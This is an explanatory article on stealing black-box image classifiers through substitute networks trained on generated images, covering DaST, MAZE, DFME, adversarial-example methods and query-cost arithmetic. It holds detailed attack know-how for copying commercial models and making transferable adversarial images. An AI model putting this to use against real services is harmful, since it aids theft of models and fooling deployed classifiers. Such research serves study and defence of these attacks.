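# Training a substitute classifier on generated images to attack a black-box model

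## Attacking an image classifier through a copy trained on generated images

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a category, such as a digit, a bird species or a type of road sign. Companies often keep these networks on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers can submit pictures and read the results, but they can't see the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Researchers call such a classifier a black box.

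An attacker can make adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, even when the classifier's weights are secret. The standard methods need the weights, so the attacker first builds a copy. The attacker sends images to the black-box classifier (the target), records its answers, and trains another classifier (the substitute) to give the same answers. The attacker knows the substitute's weights, so the standard methods work on it. The attacker then sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Many of them fool the target too, a property called transferability.

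All this requires images to send. An attacker who has none can build a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, and train it alongside the substitute. In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) were the first to train a substitute for adversarial attacks without real images. More generally, copying a model through its answers is called model extraction or model stealing. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) make it one of their four categories of threats to AI systems and note that a stolen copy can help an attacker make adversarial images.

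### What the attacker can see

The attacker can send the target any image of the right size and read the answer, but cannot see the target's weights, architecture or training images. The attacker knows that the target classifies images, so a convolutional network, the usual design for images, is a sensible choice for the substitute.

The target may answer a query with a soft label or a hard label. For a task with $K$ classes, a soft label is the full list of probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$ that the target assigns to an image, and a hard label is only the class with the highest probability. Zhou and colleagues treat these as two separate scenarios. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, consider hard labels the more realistic assumption because attackers more often have access to labels than to probabilities. But a hard label carries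 less information, because an image that the target puts at 51% cat and 49% dog gets the same answer as one it puts at 99% cat.

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may send. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker query freely, while *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes that every answer costs money or takes time.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them by the attacker's data: images from the target's own distribution, different images of the same kind of thing, unrelated images, or no real images. They add that earlier work had overlooked pretrained models. An attacker who starts the substitute from weights that someone else trained on similar pictures is in effect using outside data. Strict versions of the data-free attack therefore rule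 out both outside images and pretrained image models.

Oliynyk and colleagues list the three usual measures of success. Accuracy is the substitute's score on the real test set for the target's task. Fidelity is the share of test images on which the substitute and target agree. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the target, which papers on adversarial attacks usually report as the attack success rate. Many papers report only one or two of these, and a higher score on one doesn't always mean a higher score on another. In one of Papernot's experiments, on German traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%. Higher accuracy in a substitute is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence of a better attack.

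### How the adversarial examples are made

Write $x$ for a clean image, $y$ for its correct class and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds. To keep the change hard to notice, the attacker bounds its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

With $p = \infty$ the bound limits how much any single pixel value may change, and with $p = 2$ it limits the overall length of the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target assigns $x + \delta$ any class other than $y$. A targeted attack is harder because the target must assign the wrong class the attacker chose.

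The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds $\delta$ in one step. Let $S$ be the substitute and $c(S, x, y)$ its classification loss, a number that grows as the substitute becomes more wrong about $x$. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, c(S, x, y)\big).$$

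The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that it stays within the bound:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, c(S, x_k, y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps and projects each result back into the allowed region. It usually starts from a random point inside that region. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class.

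The gradients in these formulas are all gradients of the substitute, so the target does not need to have any. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the same approach works against decision trees, which are not differentiable.

Attackers can also target a black box without a substitute. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes score-based attacks, which adjust an image by repeatedly querying the target for its probabilities, and decision-based attacks, which do the same using only hard labels. Both need a new series of queries for each image. An attacker who uses a substitute queries the target only during training and can then make adversarial examples offline.

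### Why the query images matter

In principle, the attacker could copy the target perfectly by querying it on every possible image, but there are far too many. Papernot and colleagues tried random samples of Gaussian noise instead, but their substitutes learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for.

So they began with a few real images. Their target was a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service which returned only hard labels. In one version they drew 100 digits by hand with a laptop trackpad. They labelled these by querying the target, trained a substitute, and then made a new image from each old one:

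$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\big(J_S(x)[\tilde{T}(x)]\big).$$

Here $\tilde{T}(x)$ is the target's hard label for $x$, $J_S(x)[\tilde{T}(x)]$ describes how the substitute's score for that class changes with each pixel, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output varies most, which is where more labels from the target should help. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 drawings into 6,400 images. The substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Starting from 150 digits from a standard test set raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the target's misclassification rate to 84.24%.

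Orekondy and colleagues dropped even the requirement that the images resemble the target's task. In Knockoff Nets, the attacker sends the target photographs drawn at random from a large public collection and trains a copy on the soft labels it returns. They reported that images from a different distribution still produced a copy that performed well, and that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. If this were true in every case, attackers would have little reason to train a generator.

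*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the DFME method, tested how well a classifier can be copied using different sets of query images. One target classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks, and the other on SVHN, which has house-number digits from street photographs. The query images came from these two datasets, from CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, and from MNIST, which has handwritten digits in greyscale. The tests allowed at most 50,000 distinct images from each dataset.

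| Query images | Accuracy of the copy, CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | Accuracy of the copy, SVHN target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the choice of images matters a great deal. CIFAR-100 works nearly as well as the original data, but both datasets come from the same larger collection of photographs, so using CIFAR-100 is close to having the original images. Images of house numbers lower the copy's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, and noise leaves it at chance level. The choice matters far less for the SVHN target, where even noise yields a copy with over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is easier for a network to learn. A data-free attack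 that does well on a digit benchmark may therefore owe little of its success to the generator.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) had found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*. Their copy reached 91.2% accuracy when trained on a related set of photographs, 44.5% when trained on unrelated street scenes and 10.1% when trained on noise.

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, have a plausible explanation for why noise is so useless for CIFAR-10. They gave 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the networks labelled most of the images as birds or frogs. A copy trained on these labels would learn almost nothing about the boundaries between the other classes.

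I don't think these results contradict Knockoff Nets.

The photographs in that attack came from ImageNet, which is broad enough to include something close to most everyday objects, whereas images of house numbers show only digits. The attacker in Knockoff Nets also starts from pretrained networks, as *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes, and gets full soft labels. Broad public photographs are a good choice when they resemble the target's task, and they require fewer queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives a figure of thousands, compared with millions for attacks that train a generator. The case for a generator is strongest when suitable images are hard to find, as with medical scans, and private data of this kind is often the hardest to imitate.

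### Where the idea came from

The generator came from research on knowledge distillation, which did not involve attacks. Knowledge distillation shrinks a neural network by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large one, the teacher. Engineers normally train the student on the teacher's training images, but these are sometimes private or too numerous to share, and in 2019 several groups looked for ways to do without them.

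Micaelli and Storkey set up a contest. Their generator turns noise into images and trains to find ones on which the student's output differs from the teacher's. The student then trains to match the teacher on those images, which forces the generator to look elsewhere. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i},$$

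where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class $i$. For every update of the generator they made ten updates of the student, so that it had time to catch up.

After about a tenth of the training run, most of the generated images had become high-frequency patterns with no meaning to a person. The student still learned from them, reaching 94.06% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 95.88% for a student trained with all the real images. On CIFAR-10, which is more varied, one student reached 83.69%, while its teacher reached 94.73%.

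In another test, real images were changed step by step until the student switched to a chosen wrong class, while the researchers recorded how far the teacher moved towards the same class. On SVHN the two networks' probabilities for that class differed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.64 for a student distilled from real images. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.22 and 0.68. Changes that fooled the student trained on generated images therefore tended to move the teacher towards the same wrong class. Micaelli and Storkey attribute this to the contest between generator and student, which concentrates training near the class boundaries that an adversarial example has to cross. The result is encouraging for an attacker, although the researchers had full access to the teacher.

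Fang and colleagues used a similar contest because the student's disagreement with the teacher cannot be measured over every possible image. If the generator always finds images on which the two differ more than average, their disagreement on those images is an upper bound on the average disagreement over all images, so the student can be trained to reduce that bound instead. The argument depends on the generator finding such images, which is not guaranteed. They also replaced the KL divergence with the mean absolute difference between outputs, because the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the student approaches the teacher and gives the generator little signal to learn from. Their CIFAR-10 student reached 93.3% accuracy, close to the 93.9% they got with the original training images.

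### The gradient that the attacker lacks

In the attack, the target takes the place of the teacher and the substitute that of the student. Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the substitute with weights $\theta$, and $G$ the generator with weights $\phi$, which turns a noise vector $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a disagreement loss, any measure of how far two outputs differ. The contest is then

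$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The attacker can train the substitute in the usual way, treating the target's output as a fixed label, because that output does not depend on the substitute's parameters $\theta$.

The generator is another matter. Changing $\phi$ changes the image, and changing the image changes both outputs. By the chain rule,

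$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left[\left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} + \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S}\right].$$

The attacker owns the generator and the substitute, so they can compute $\partial x/\partial\phi$ and $\partial S/\partial x$. With soft labels, they can also compute the two derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ from the outputs. The only missing factor is $\partial T/\partial x$, which describes how the target's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Computing it exactly requires working backwards through the target's weights, which engineers have in distillation but an attacker outside the company does not.

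For example, suppose the target gives an image a higher score for "frog" than the substitute does. The disagreement grows if the target's score rises or the substitute's falls. The attacker can work out which change to the image lowers the substitute's score, but not how the same change affects the target's. If both scores fall by the same amount, the disagreement stays the same and the generator has not improved.

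The problem is worst at the start, because a substitute with random weights cannot help identify informative images. For this reason, Fang and colleagues called the teacher's gradient "indispensable" early in training. Measuring the missing term one pixel value at a time would take 3,072 extra queries for a single 32 by 32 colour image.

Attacks differ in how they train the generator without direct access to the target's gradient. DaST uses the substitute's gradient and adds a loss that pushes the generator to produce images of every class. MAZE and DFME keep the original adversarial training between generator and substitute, and use extra queries to estimate the target's gradient. Other attacks train the generator to produce images that help the substitute learn. Another approach is to train two substitutes and train the generator to produce images on which they disagree, since the attacker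 can compute the gradients of both. Some attacks relax the data-free condition and start from outside images or a pretrained image generator.

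## DaST: the first data-free substitute, with control over labels

Zhou and colleagues presented DaST, short for data-free substitute training, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Like the 2019 distillation methods, it trains a generator in competition with a network learning to copy another. It adds a way to generate images of a chosen class, so that the substitute is trained on examples of every class.

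### The game and its two distances

Zhou and colleagues describe the contest between generator and substitute as a two-player game in which the target acts as referee. Both players' losses depend on its answers, but it never changes. With $x = G(z)$ as before, the game is

$$\max_{G}\,\min_{S}\; d\big(T(x),\,S(x)\big).$$

The distance $d$ depends on what the target returns. For soft labels it is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the outputs, which for a single image is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities:

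$$d(T,S) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(t_i - s_i)^2}.$$

For hard labels, the distance is the cross-entropy, $d(T,S) = -\log s_c$, where $c$ is the class the target returned. Suppose a two-class target returns the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the substitute gives (0.6, 0.4). The soft-label distance is about 0.42. If the target returned only its top class, the distance would be $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51.

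The substitute trains to lower $d$. For the generator, which trains to raise $d$, Zhou and colleagues use the loss $e^{-d}$ instead of the simpler $-d$, and say only that this keeps training stable. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a generator trained on $-d$ could keep lowering its loss by making a few extreme disagreements more extreme. By contrast, $e^{-d}$ always lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient, $-e^{-d}\,\nabla d$, shrinks as the disagreement grows.

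### One branch for each class

DaST borrows its design from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In an ordinary GAN, a second network compares the generated images with real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic and varied output. DaST has no real images, so Zhou and colleagues worried that the target would put nearly all the generated images into a few classes, leaving the substitute with few examples of the others.

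Their generator therefore has $K$ branches, one for each class. For each image, the attacker draws a noise vector $z$ and a class $n$ at random. The noise passes through branch $n$, a stack of upsampling layers that expand it into a larger array, and then through convolutional layers that all the branches share. In the notes published with their code, Zhou and colleagues recommend a batch size divisible by $K$, which lets every branch supply the same number of images.

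Separate branches don't guarantee that the target will recognise the output of the third branch as the third class. For that, Zhou and colleagues add a label-control loss. Ideally it would be the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the requested class, $-\log t_n$. But training the generator on this loss requires the target's gradient, which, as they point out, would break the rules of a black-box attack. So they put the substitute in the target's place:

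$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log s_n, \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(T,S)} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_C, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

The justification is that the substitute becomes more like the target during training. This doesn't help at the start, because the target could assign any class to an image that the untrained substitute assigns to the third class. Control over labels improves only as the substitute improves, and the substitute needs varied labels to improve. Zhou and colleagues expect both to improve together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) made the same replacement in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* and report that their experiments support it. But the DaST paper has no experiment that removes the branches or the label-control loss, so it is hard to say how much either contributes.

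The design also requires the attacker to know how many classes there are. *DST* (2022), which proposes a rival attack, calls this assumption unreasonable when the attacker has no data. The objection is weak for soft labels, since the attacker can count the probabilities in a single answer. It is stronger for hard labels, where the attacker learns that a class exists only when a query returns it. A generator with one branch per class would also become unwieldy for a task with a thousand classes, and Zhou and colleagues tested only ten-class tasks.

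### Where the generator's gradient comes from

Replacing the target with the substitute removes the target from the label-control loss, $\mathcal{L}_C$, but the first term of the generator's loss, $e^{-d(T,S)}$, still contains it. The DaST paper explains why $\mathcal{L}_C$ can't use the target's gradient, then updates the generator with the full loss without explaining how to differentiate the first term. The notes published with the code don't explain this either.

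Hong, Huang and Chen (2022), in *MEGA*, give the most likely answer. According to them, DaST treats the target's output as a constant vector, so it needs no approximation of the target's gradient. This amounts to setting $\partial T/\partial x$ to zero, and the generator's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_G \approx \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\left[-e^{-d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial S} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_C}{\partial S}\right].$$

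The attacker can compute every factor in this expression. Each round of training then takes one batch of queries. The attacker generates images, records the target's outputs, updates the substitute, and uses the same outputs to update the generator.

For soft labels, the price is a biased gradient, because the calculation ignores how the target's own answer shifts when the image changes.

For hard labels, treating the target's output as constant gives the exact gradient almost everywhere. A small change to an image usually leaves the target's top class unchanged, so the derivative of the hard label is zero except at the boundaries between classes, where the label jumps. However, this gradient provides no information about where those boundaries are.

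### How the two losses interact

The hard-label case also makes it possible to work out which images the combined loss favours. Suppose the attacker requests class $n$ and the target agrees that the image belongs to $n$. Then $d = -\log s_n$, so $e^{-d}$ is simply $s_n$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_G = s_n - \alpha \log s_n.$$

The derivative with respect to $s_n$ is $1 - \alpha/s_n$, which is zero at $s_n = \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the substitute gives the correct class a probability of 20%. Such images are useful queries because the target places them in the requested class and the substitute mostly doesn't. A larger $\alpha$ would favour images that the substitute already classifies well. At $\alpha = 1$, the minimum is at $s_n = 1$, where the substitute has nothing left to learn from the image.

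Suppose the target assigns the image to a different class, $m$. Both terms then push the generator to lower $s_m$ and raise $s_n$. The loss is lowest for an image that the substitute confidently assigns to $n$ but the target assigns to $m$. Querying that image corrects a mistake in the substitute, but it adds another example of $m$ to the training data when the attacker asked for $n$. The label-control loss controls the substitute's labels, so the target's labels can remain uneven even if the generator minimises its loss perfectly.

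### Does a perfect match follow?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the best possible substitute matches the target's output on every image. The substitute's loss is then 0, and the disagreement part of the generator's loss is $e^0 = 1$, its highest value. Adversarial examples made on this substitute would succeed as often as those from a white-box attack, which uses the target's own weights.

The last step is correct for soft labels. If two classifiers give identical probabilities for every possible image, their gradients are also identical, and FGSM or BIM will produce the same adversarial examples from either. If only the top classes match, any image that fools the substitute still fools the target. But the gradients can differ, so an attack on the substitute might find more or fewer such images than an attack on the target.

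Training compares the two classifiers only on images that the generator produces, so it doesn't ensure that they agree on every image. The attacker wants to alter real photographs, and these and their altered versions may not resemble anything the generator has made. A substitute could match the target perfectly on generated images and still behave quite differently on a real one.

The order of the max and min makes this worse. Read literally, $\max_G \min_S$ means choosing the generator first and then finding the substitute that best matches the target on that generator's images. A flexible enough substitute can match the target on the output of any fixed generator, even one that produces only a single image. The inner minimum is then zero for every generator, so the objective doesn't favor generators that cover more of the input space. The reverse order, $\min_S \max_G$, requires a substitute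 that matches the target on whatever any generator could produce, which is what the argument needs. In practice DaST alternates between updating the two networks, so it solves neither problem exactly. Zhou and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee a full match in limited time, and they propose label control to spread the generated images more widely.

Kaede Shiohara (2020) encountered this gap when reimplementing DaST on MNIST for a university course. Both networks' losses fell as expected, but the substitute's accuracy on real digits stalled at around 40%, and its adversarial examples were much less effective than the published ones. Shiohara's possible explanations are that training was unstable and that the substitute never sees real digits, so its accuracy on them isn't guaranteed. The failure shows that a substitute can be poor despite low losses on generated images, but it doesn't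 refute the published figures, because Shiohara had to guess details that the DaST paper leaves out, such as the optimiser and the number of generated samples.

The attacker therefore can't tell from the losses when the substitute is ready. The published algorithm monitors the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate to decide when to stop. If these are measured on real test images, as they are in the paper's results, an attacker without data couldn't do this. At best, they could try a few adversarial examples made from the pictures they want the target to misclassify.

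### Results with soft labels

Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with a baseline substitute trained on real images. On MNIST, the target network had four convolutional layers and both substitutes had five. The baseline was trained on the same 60,000 digits as the target. On CIFAR-10, the target was VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and both substitutes were ResNet-50, a deeper network with a different design.

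DaST made adversarial examples with FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The untargeted attacks used only images that the target model classified correctly, and the targeted attacks used only images that it had not already put in the chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target model.

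| Attack | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, DaST | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, DaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 59.72% | 69.76% | 39.10% | 39.63% |
| BIM, untargeted | 85.70% | 96.36% | 59.18% | 59.71% |
| PGD, untargeted | 37.93% | 53.99% | 35.40% | 29.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 23.34% | 27.35% | 9.76% | 13.52% |
| FGSM, targeted | 12.10% | 23.93% | 9.62% | 6.69% |
| BIM, targeted | 37.83% | 57.22% | 17.43% | 20.22% |
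| PGD, targeted | 28.95% | 47.57% | 10.46% | 14.09% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 10.32% | 23.80% | 23.15% | 26.53% |

The paper gives inconsistent values for one of these numbers. Its main MNIST table lists 20.45% for targeted FGSM, but the text implies 23.93%, and a later table lists 23.93% for the five-layer substitute and 20.45% for a smaller one. The 23.93% figure is probably right.

On MNIST, DaST beat the baseline on all eight attacks, and its substitute reached 97.82% accuracy on the real test set without being trained on any real digits. For untargeted BIM, the average change to the image was almost the same size for DaST (4.81) and the baseline (4.80), so larger changes don't explain DaST's 10.66-point lead. With hard labels, DaST did worse than the baseline on most attacks.

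DaST's substitute, trained on no real images, could beat a baseline trained on the target's own data because it was trained to reproduce the target's mistakes. The baseline, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, learned from the training set and not from the target's answers, so it could not learn those mistakes. A baseline trained on the same real digits with the target's soft labels would have been a harder test. Micaelli and Storkey's distillation results suggest that a substitute trained against a generator might still have beaten it, since their student matched its teacher across class boundaries more closely than one distilled from real images.

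The CIFAR-10 results are much less convincing. DaST's substitute was only 25.15% accurate, where guessing would give 10%, yet its untargeted BIM attack succeeded about half a percentage point more often than the baseline's. That lead is no evidence of a better substitute, because DaST also made larger changes to the images, averaging 1.18 against 1.01. Its untargeted PGD attack did worse than the baseline's despite larger changes. The fairest comparison is untargeted FGSM, where the average changes were the same size and the success rates were nearly equal.

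Attack success varies by more than half a point between training runs. According to the notes with the code, CIFAR-10 training is unstable, and one run collapsed while another reached 80% attack success. *Back in Black*, by Mahmood and colleagues, classes DaST's success rate as one with a limit on the size of the change but no limit on queries, so it isn't directly comparable to rates that attackers achieved with a fixed number of queries.

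Such an inaccurate substitute can still produce a useful attack, because an untargeted attack needs only a direction that makes the correct class less likely, and a classifier that gets many images wrong can still have gradients that point roughly that way. Some of the successes might also come from the target's sensitivity to any disturbance of that size. Zhou and colleagues didn't test random changes of equal size, which would have separated the two explanations. The targeted results support the first, because a random disturbance is unlikely to push an image into one particular wrong class, and DaST did at least as well as the baseline on three of the four targeted attacks.

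## MAZE and DFME: estimating the target's gradient to find disagreement

DaST's generator gets no information about how the target's answer changes when the image changes. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and DFME, which Truong and colleagues introduced later the same year, use extra queries to get that information. Both train the generator only to increase disagreement, as in the distillation research.

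### The case for training on disagreement

A query changes the substitute only if the target's output differs from the substitute's. If the two match, the loss is zero and the query is wasted. A generator trained to increase disagreement therefore learns to produce images that are useful as queries.

Signals that don't require querying the target can miss the substitute's worst mistakes. Suppose the substitute assigns an image a 99% probability of being a truck, while the target assigns it a 99% probability of being a ship. An attacker who looks for images on which the substitute is uncertain will miss this one. Comparing two substitutes trained on the same target outputs might not help, because both might confidently classify the image as a truck, so the attacker needs the target's output to find the error. The images on which the substitute and target disagree also change as the substitute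 learns, so the generator has to keep finding new ones.

As with DaST, the objective doesn't guarantee that a substitute trained on generated images also works on real ones. Truong and colleagues looked at images generated at the end of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and saw no similarity to the original photographs.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Both attacks use forward differences, a simple kind of zeroth-order gradient estimation, which approximates a gradient from a function's values alone. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the disagreement between target and substitute on an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and moves the image a short distance $\varepsilon$ along it. (This $\varepsilon$ is only a step size, unrelated to the bound on adversarial changes.) To a first approximation,

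$$\mathcal{L}(x+\varepsilon u) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\, u^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x).$$

The attacker can calculate both values of $\mathcal{L}$ from the two networks' outputs, and so can solve for the slope $u^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. Multiplying the slope by $u$ turns it back into a vector, which points along $u$ if the disagreement rises in that direction and the opposite way if it falls:

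$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\varepsilon u)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u \;\approx\; u\,u^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x).$$

Averaged over all directions, the matrix $uu^{\top}$ equals the identity matrix divided by $d$. Its off-diagonal entries cancel by symmetry. Its $d$ diagonal entries are the squared components of a vector of length 1, so they add up to 1, and no component is special, so each averages $1/d$. Multiplying by $d$ therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average, and using $m$ directions makes it less noisy:

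$$\hat\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\varepsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i.$$

Kariyappa and colleagues use ten directions, while Truong and colleagues use one. Both set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001.

Suppose a toy image has two pixel values, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$. Let the target's score for "frog" be $3x_1 + x_2$ and the substitute's be $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and let the disagreement be the target's score minus the substitute's. The scores are 1.7 and 1.4, so the disagreement is 0.3. Its true gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the attacker should brighten the first pixel and darken the second to increase it. But the attacker knows only the substitute's formula. Treating the target's output as a constant, as DaST apparently does, gives the direction $(-2, -2)$. A step in that direction lowers both scores equally, so the disagreement stays at 0.3.

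Now the attacker sends two extra queries, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to keep the numbers readable.

| Direction $u$ | Image queried | Disagreement | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.56, 0.28) | 0.28 | −0.2 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.58, 0.14) | 0.44 | 1.4 | (2.24, −1.68) |

The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient, $(1, -1)$, because the scores are linear and the two directions are perpendicular. A small step along the first estimate alone still raises the disagreement, even though it darkens both pixels, because the estimate's inner product with the true gradient is $0.08$. With one direction and a small enough $\varepsilon$, this inner product is $d\,(u^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L})^2$, which is never negative.

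A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so ten random directions cover very little of the space. The cosine between a single-direction estimate and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, where 1 means a perfect match. Ten directions raise it to about 0.06. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) compared DFME's estimates with the target's true gradient and found them less accurate than a gradient taken from a second substitute.

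The generator can still learn from such estimates because its training combines thousands of updates, each computed from a whole batch of images. The errors point in random directions and largely cancel, while the small correct part of each estimate adds up.

The method does depend on soft labels, because a hard label almost never changes over a step this small.

### Where to apply the estimate

The attacker wants to update the generator's weights, so it might seem natural to nudge the weights at random and watch the disagreement. Kariyappa and colleagues found this impractical because a generator can have millions of weights, and the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of values. For a generator with one million weights, it would take about 325 times as many queries as for a 3,072-value image. It would also throw away something the attacker already knows,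 namely how each weight affects the image. So both attacks estimate the gradient for the image and then pass it back through the generator exactly:

$$\hat\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\hat\nabla_x\mathcal{L}.$$

The attacker could also compute the substitute's part of the image gradient exactly and estimate only the target's part from the same queries, but late in training this is noisier than estimating the difference between the two networks' gradients directly. The estimation error grows with the magnitude of the vector being estimated. By that stage, the two networks respond to most changes in the image in much the same way, so the difference between their gradients is much smaller than either gradient.

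DFME also keeps the query images valid. Its generator ends with a hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. Nudging a pixel that is already at 0.9999 could push it past 1, and the target might reject the image. Truong and colleagues therefore nudge the values that go into the tanh. If $h$ denotes these values, so that $x = \tanh(h)$, the attacker queries $\tanh(h + \varepsilon u)$, which always stays in range. The attacker then estimates the gradient for $h$ and passes it back through the layers before the tanh.

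A related problem remains with real services. A step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes each one by about 0.00002, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image file are about 0.008 apart on the same scale. A service that accepts only such files would round the change away and return the same answer twice. The attacker could take larger steps, but the slope estimate would be less accurate. In the published experiments, the researchers ran the targets themselves and could give them unrounded numbers.

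*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) applies forward differences to images without a generator, to avoid the extra work of training one. It starts each image as smooth random noise and adjusts it until the target assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. It draws each random direction as a coarse 4 by 4 grid and enlarges it to full size. For colour images, it switches to an 8 by 8 grid once confidence reaches 50%, so the search covers 48 dimensions and later 192, instead of 3,072. An attacker with a generator could also use coarse grids. But ZOPGA-KD finishes all its images before it trains the student, so it can't adapt them to the student's mistakes. Each estimate also improves only one image, whereas an estimate used to train a generator can also improve later images.

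### What a round of training costs

Each time the generator trains on an image, the attacker needs the target's answer for the image itself and for $m$ shifted copies, which makes $m+1$ queries. Training the substitute on an image takes one. If a round has $N_G$ generator updates and $N_C$ substitute updates, each on a batch of $B$ images, its cost is

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big).$$

MAZE uses batches of 128, with one generator update and five substitute updates per round. With $m=10$, each round takes $128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$ queries, so a budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds. DFME uses batches of 256 and $m=1$, so each round takes $256 \times (2+5) = 1{,}792$ queries, and its budget of 20 million allows about 11,200 rounds.

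The share of the query budget that trains the substitute directly is $N_C/(N_C + (m+1)N_G)$. In DFME this is 71% when $m=1$ and 31% when $m=10$. The shifted copies are so close to the original image that training the substitute on the target's outputs for them would add almost nothing. A larger $m$ therefore gives better gradient estimates but leaves fewer queries for training the substitute. MAZE partly makes up for this by retraining the substitute on stored outputs, which requires no new queries.

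Truong and colleagues measured how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions.

| Directions ($m$) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries needed (millions) | 10.04 | 10.02 | 16.33 | 13.80 | 20.00 |

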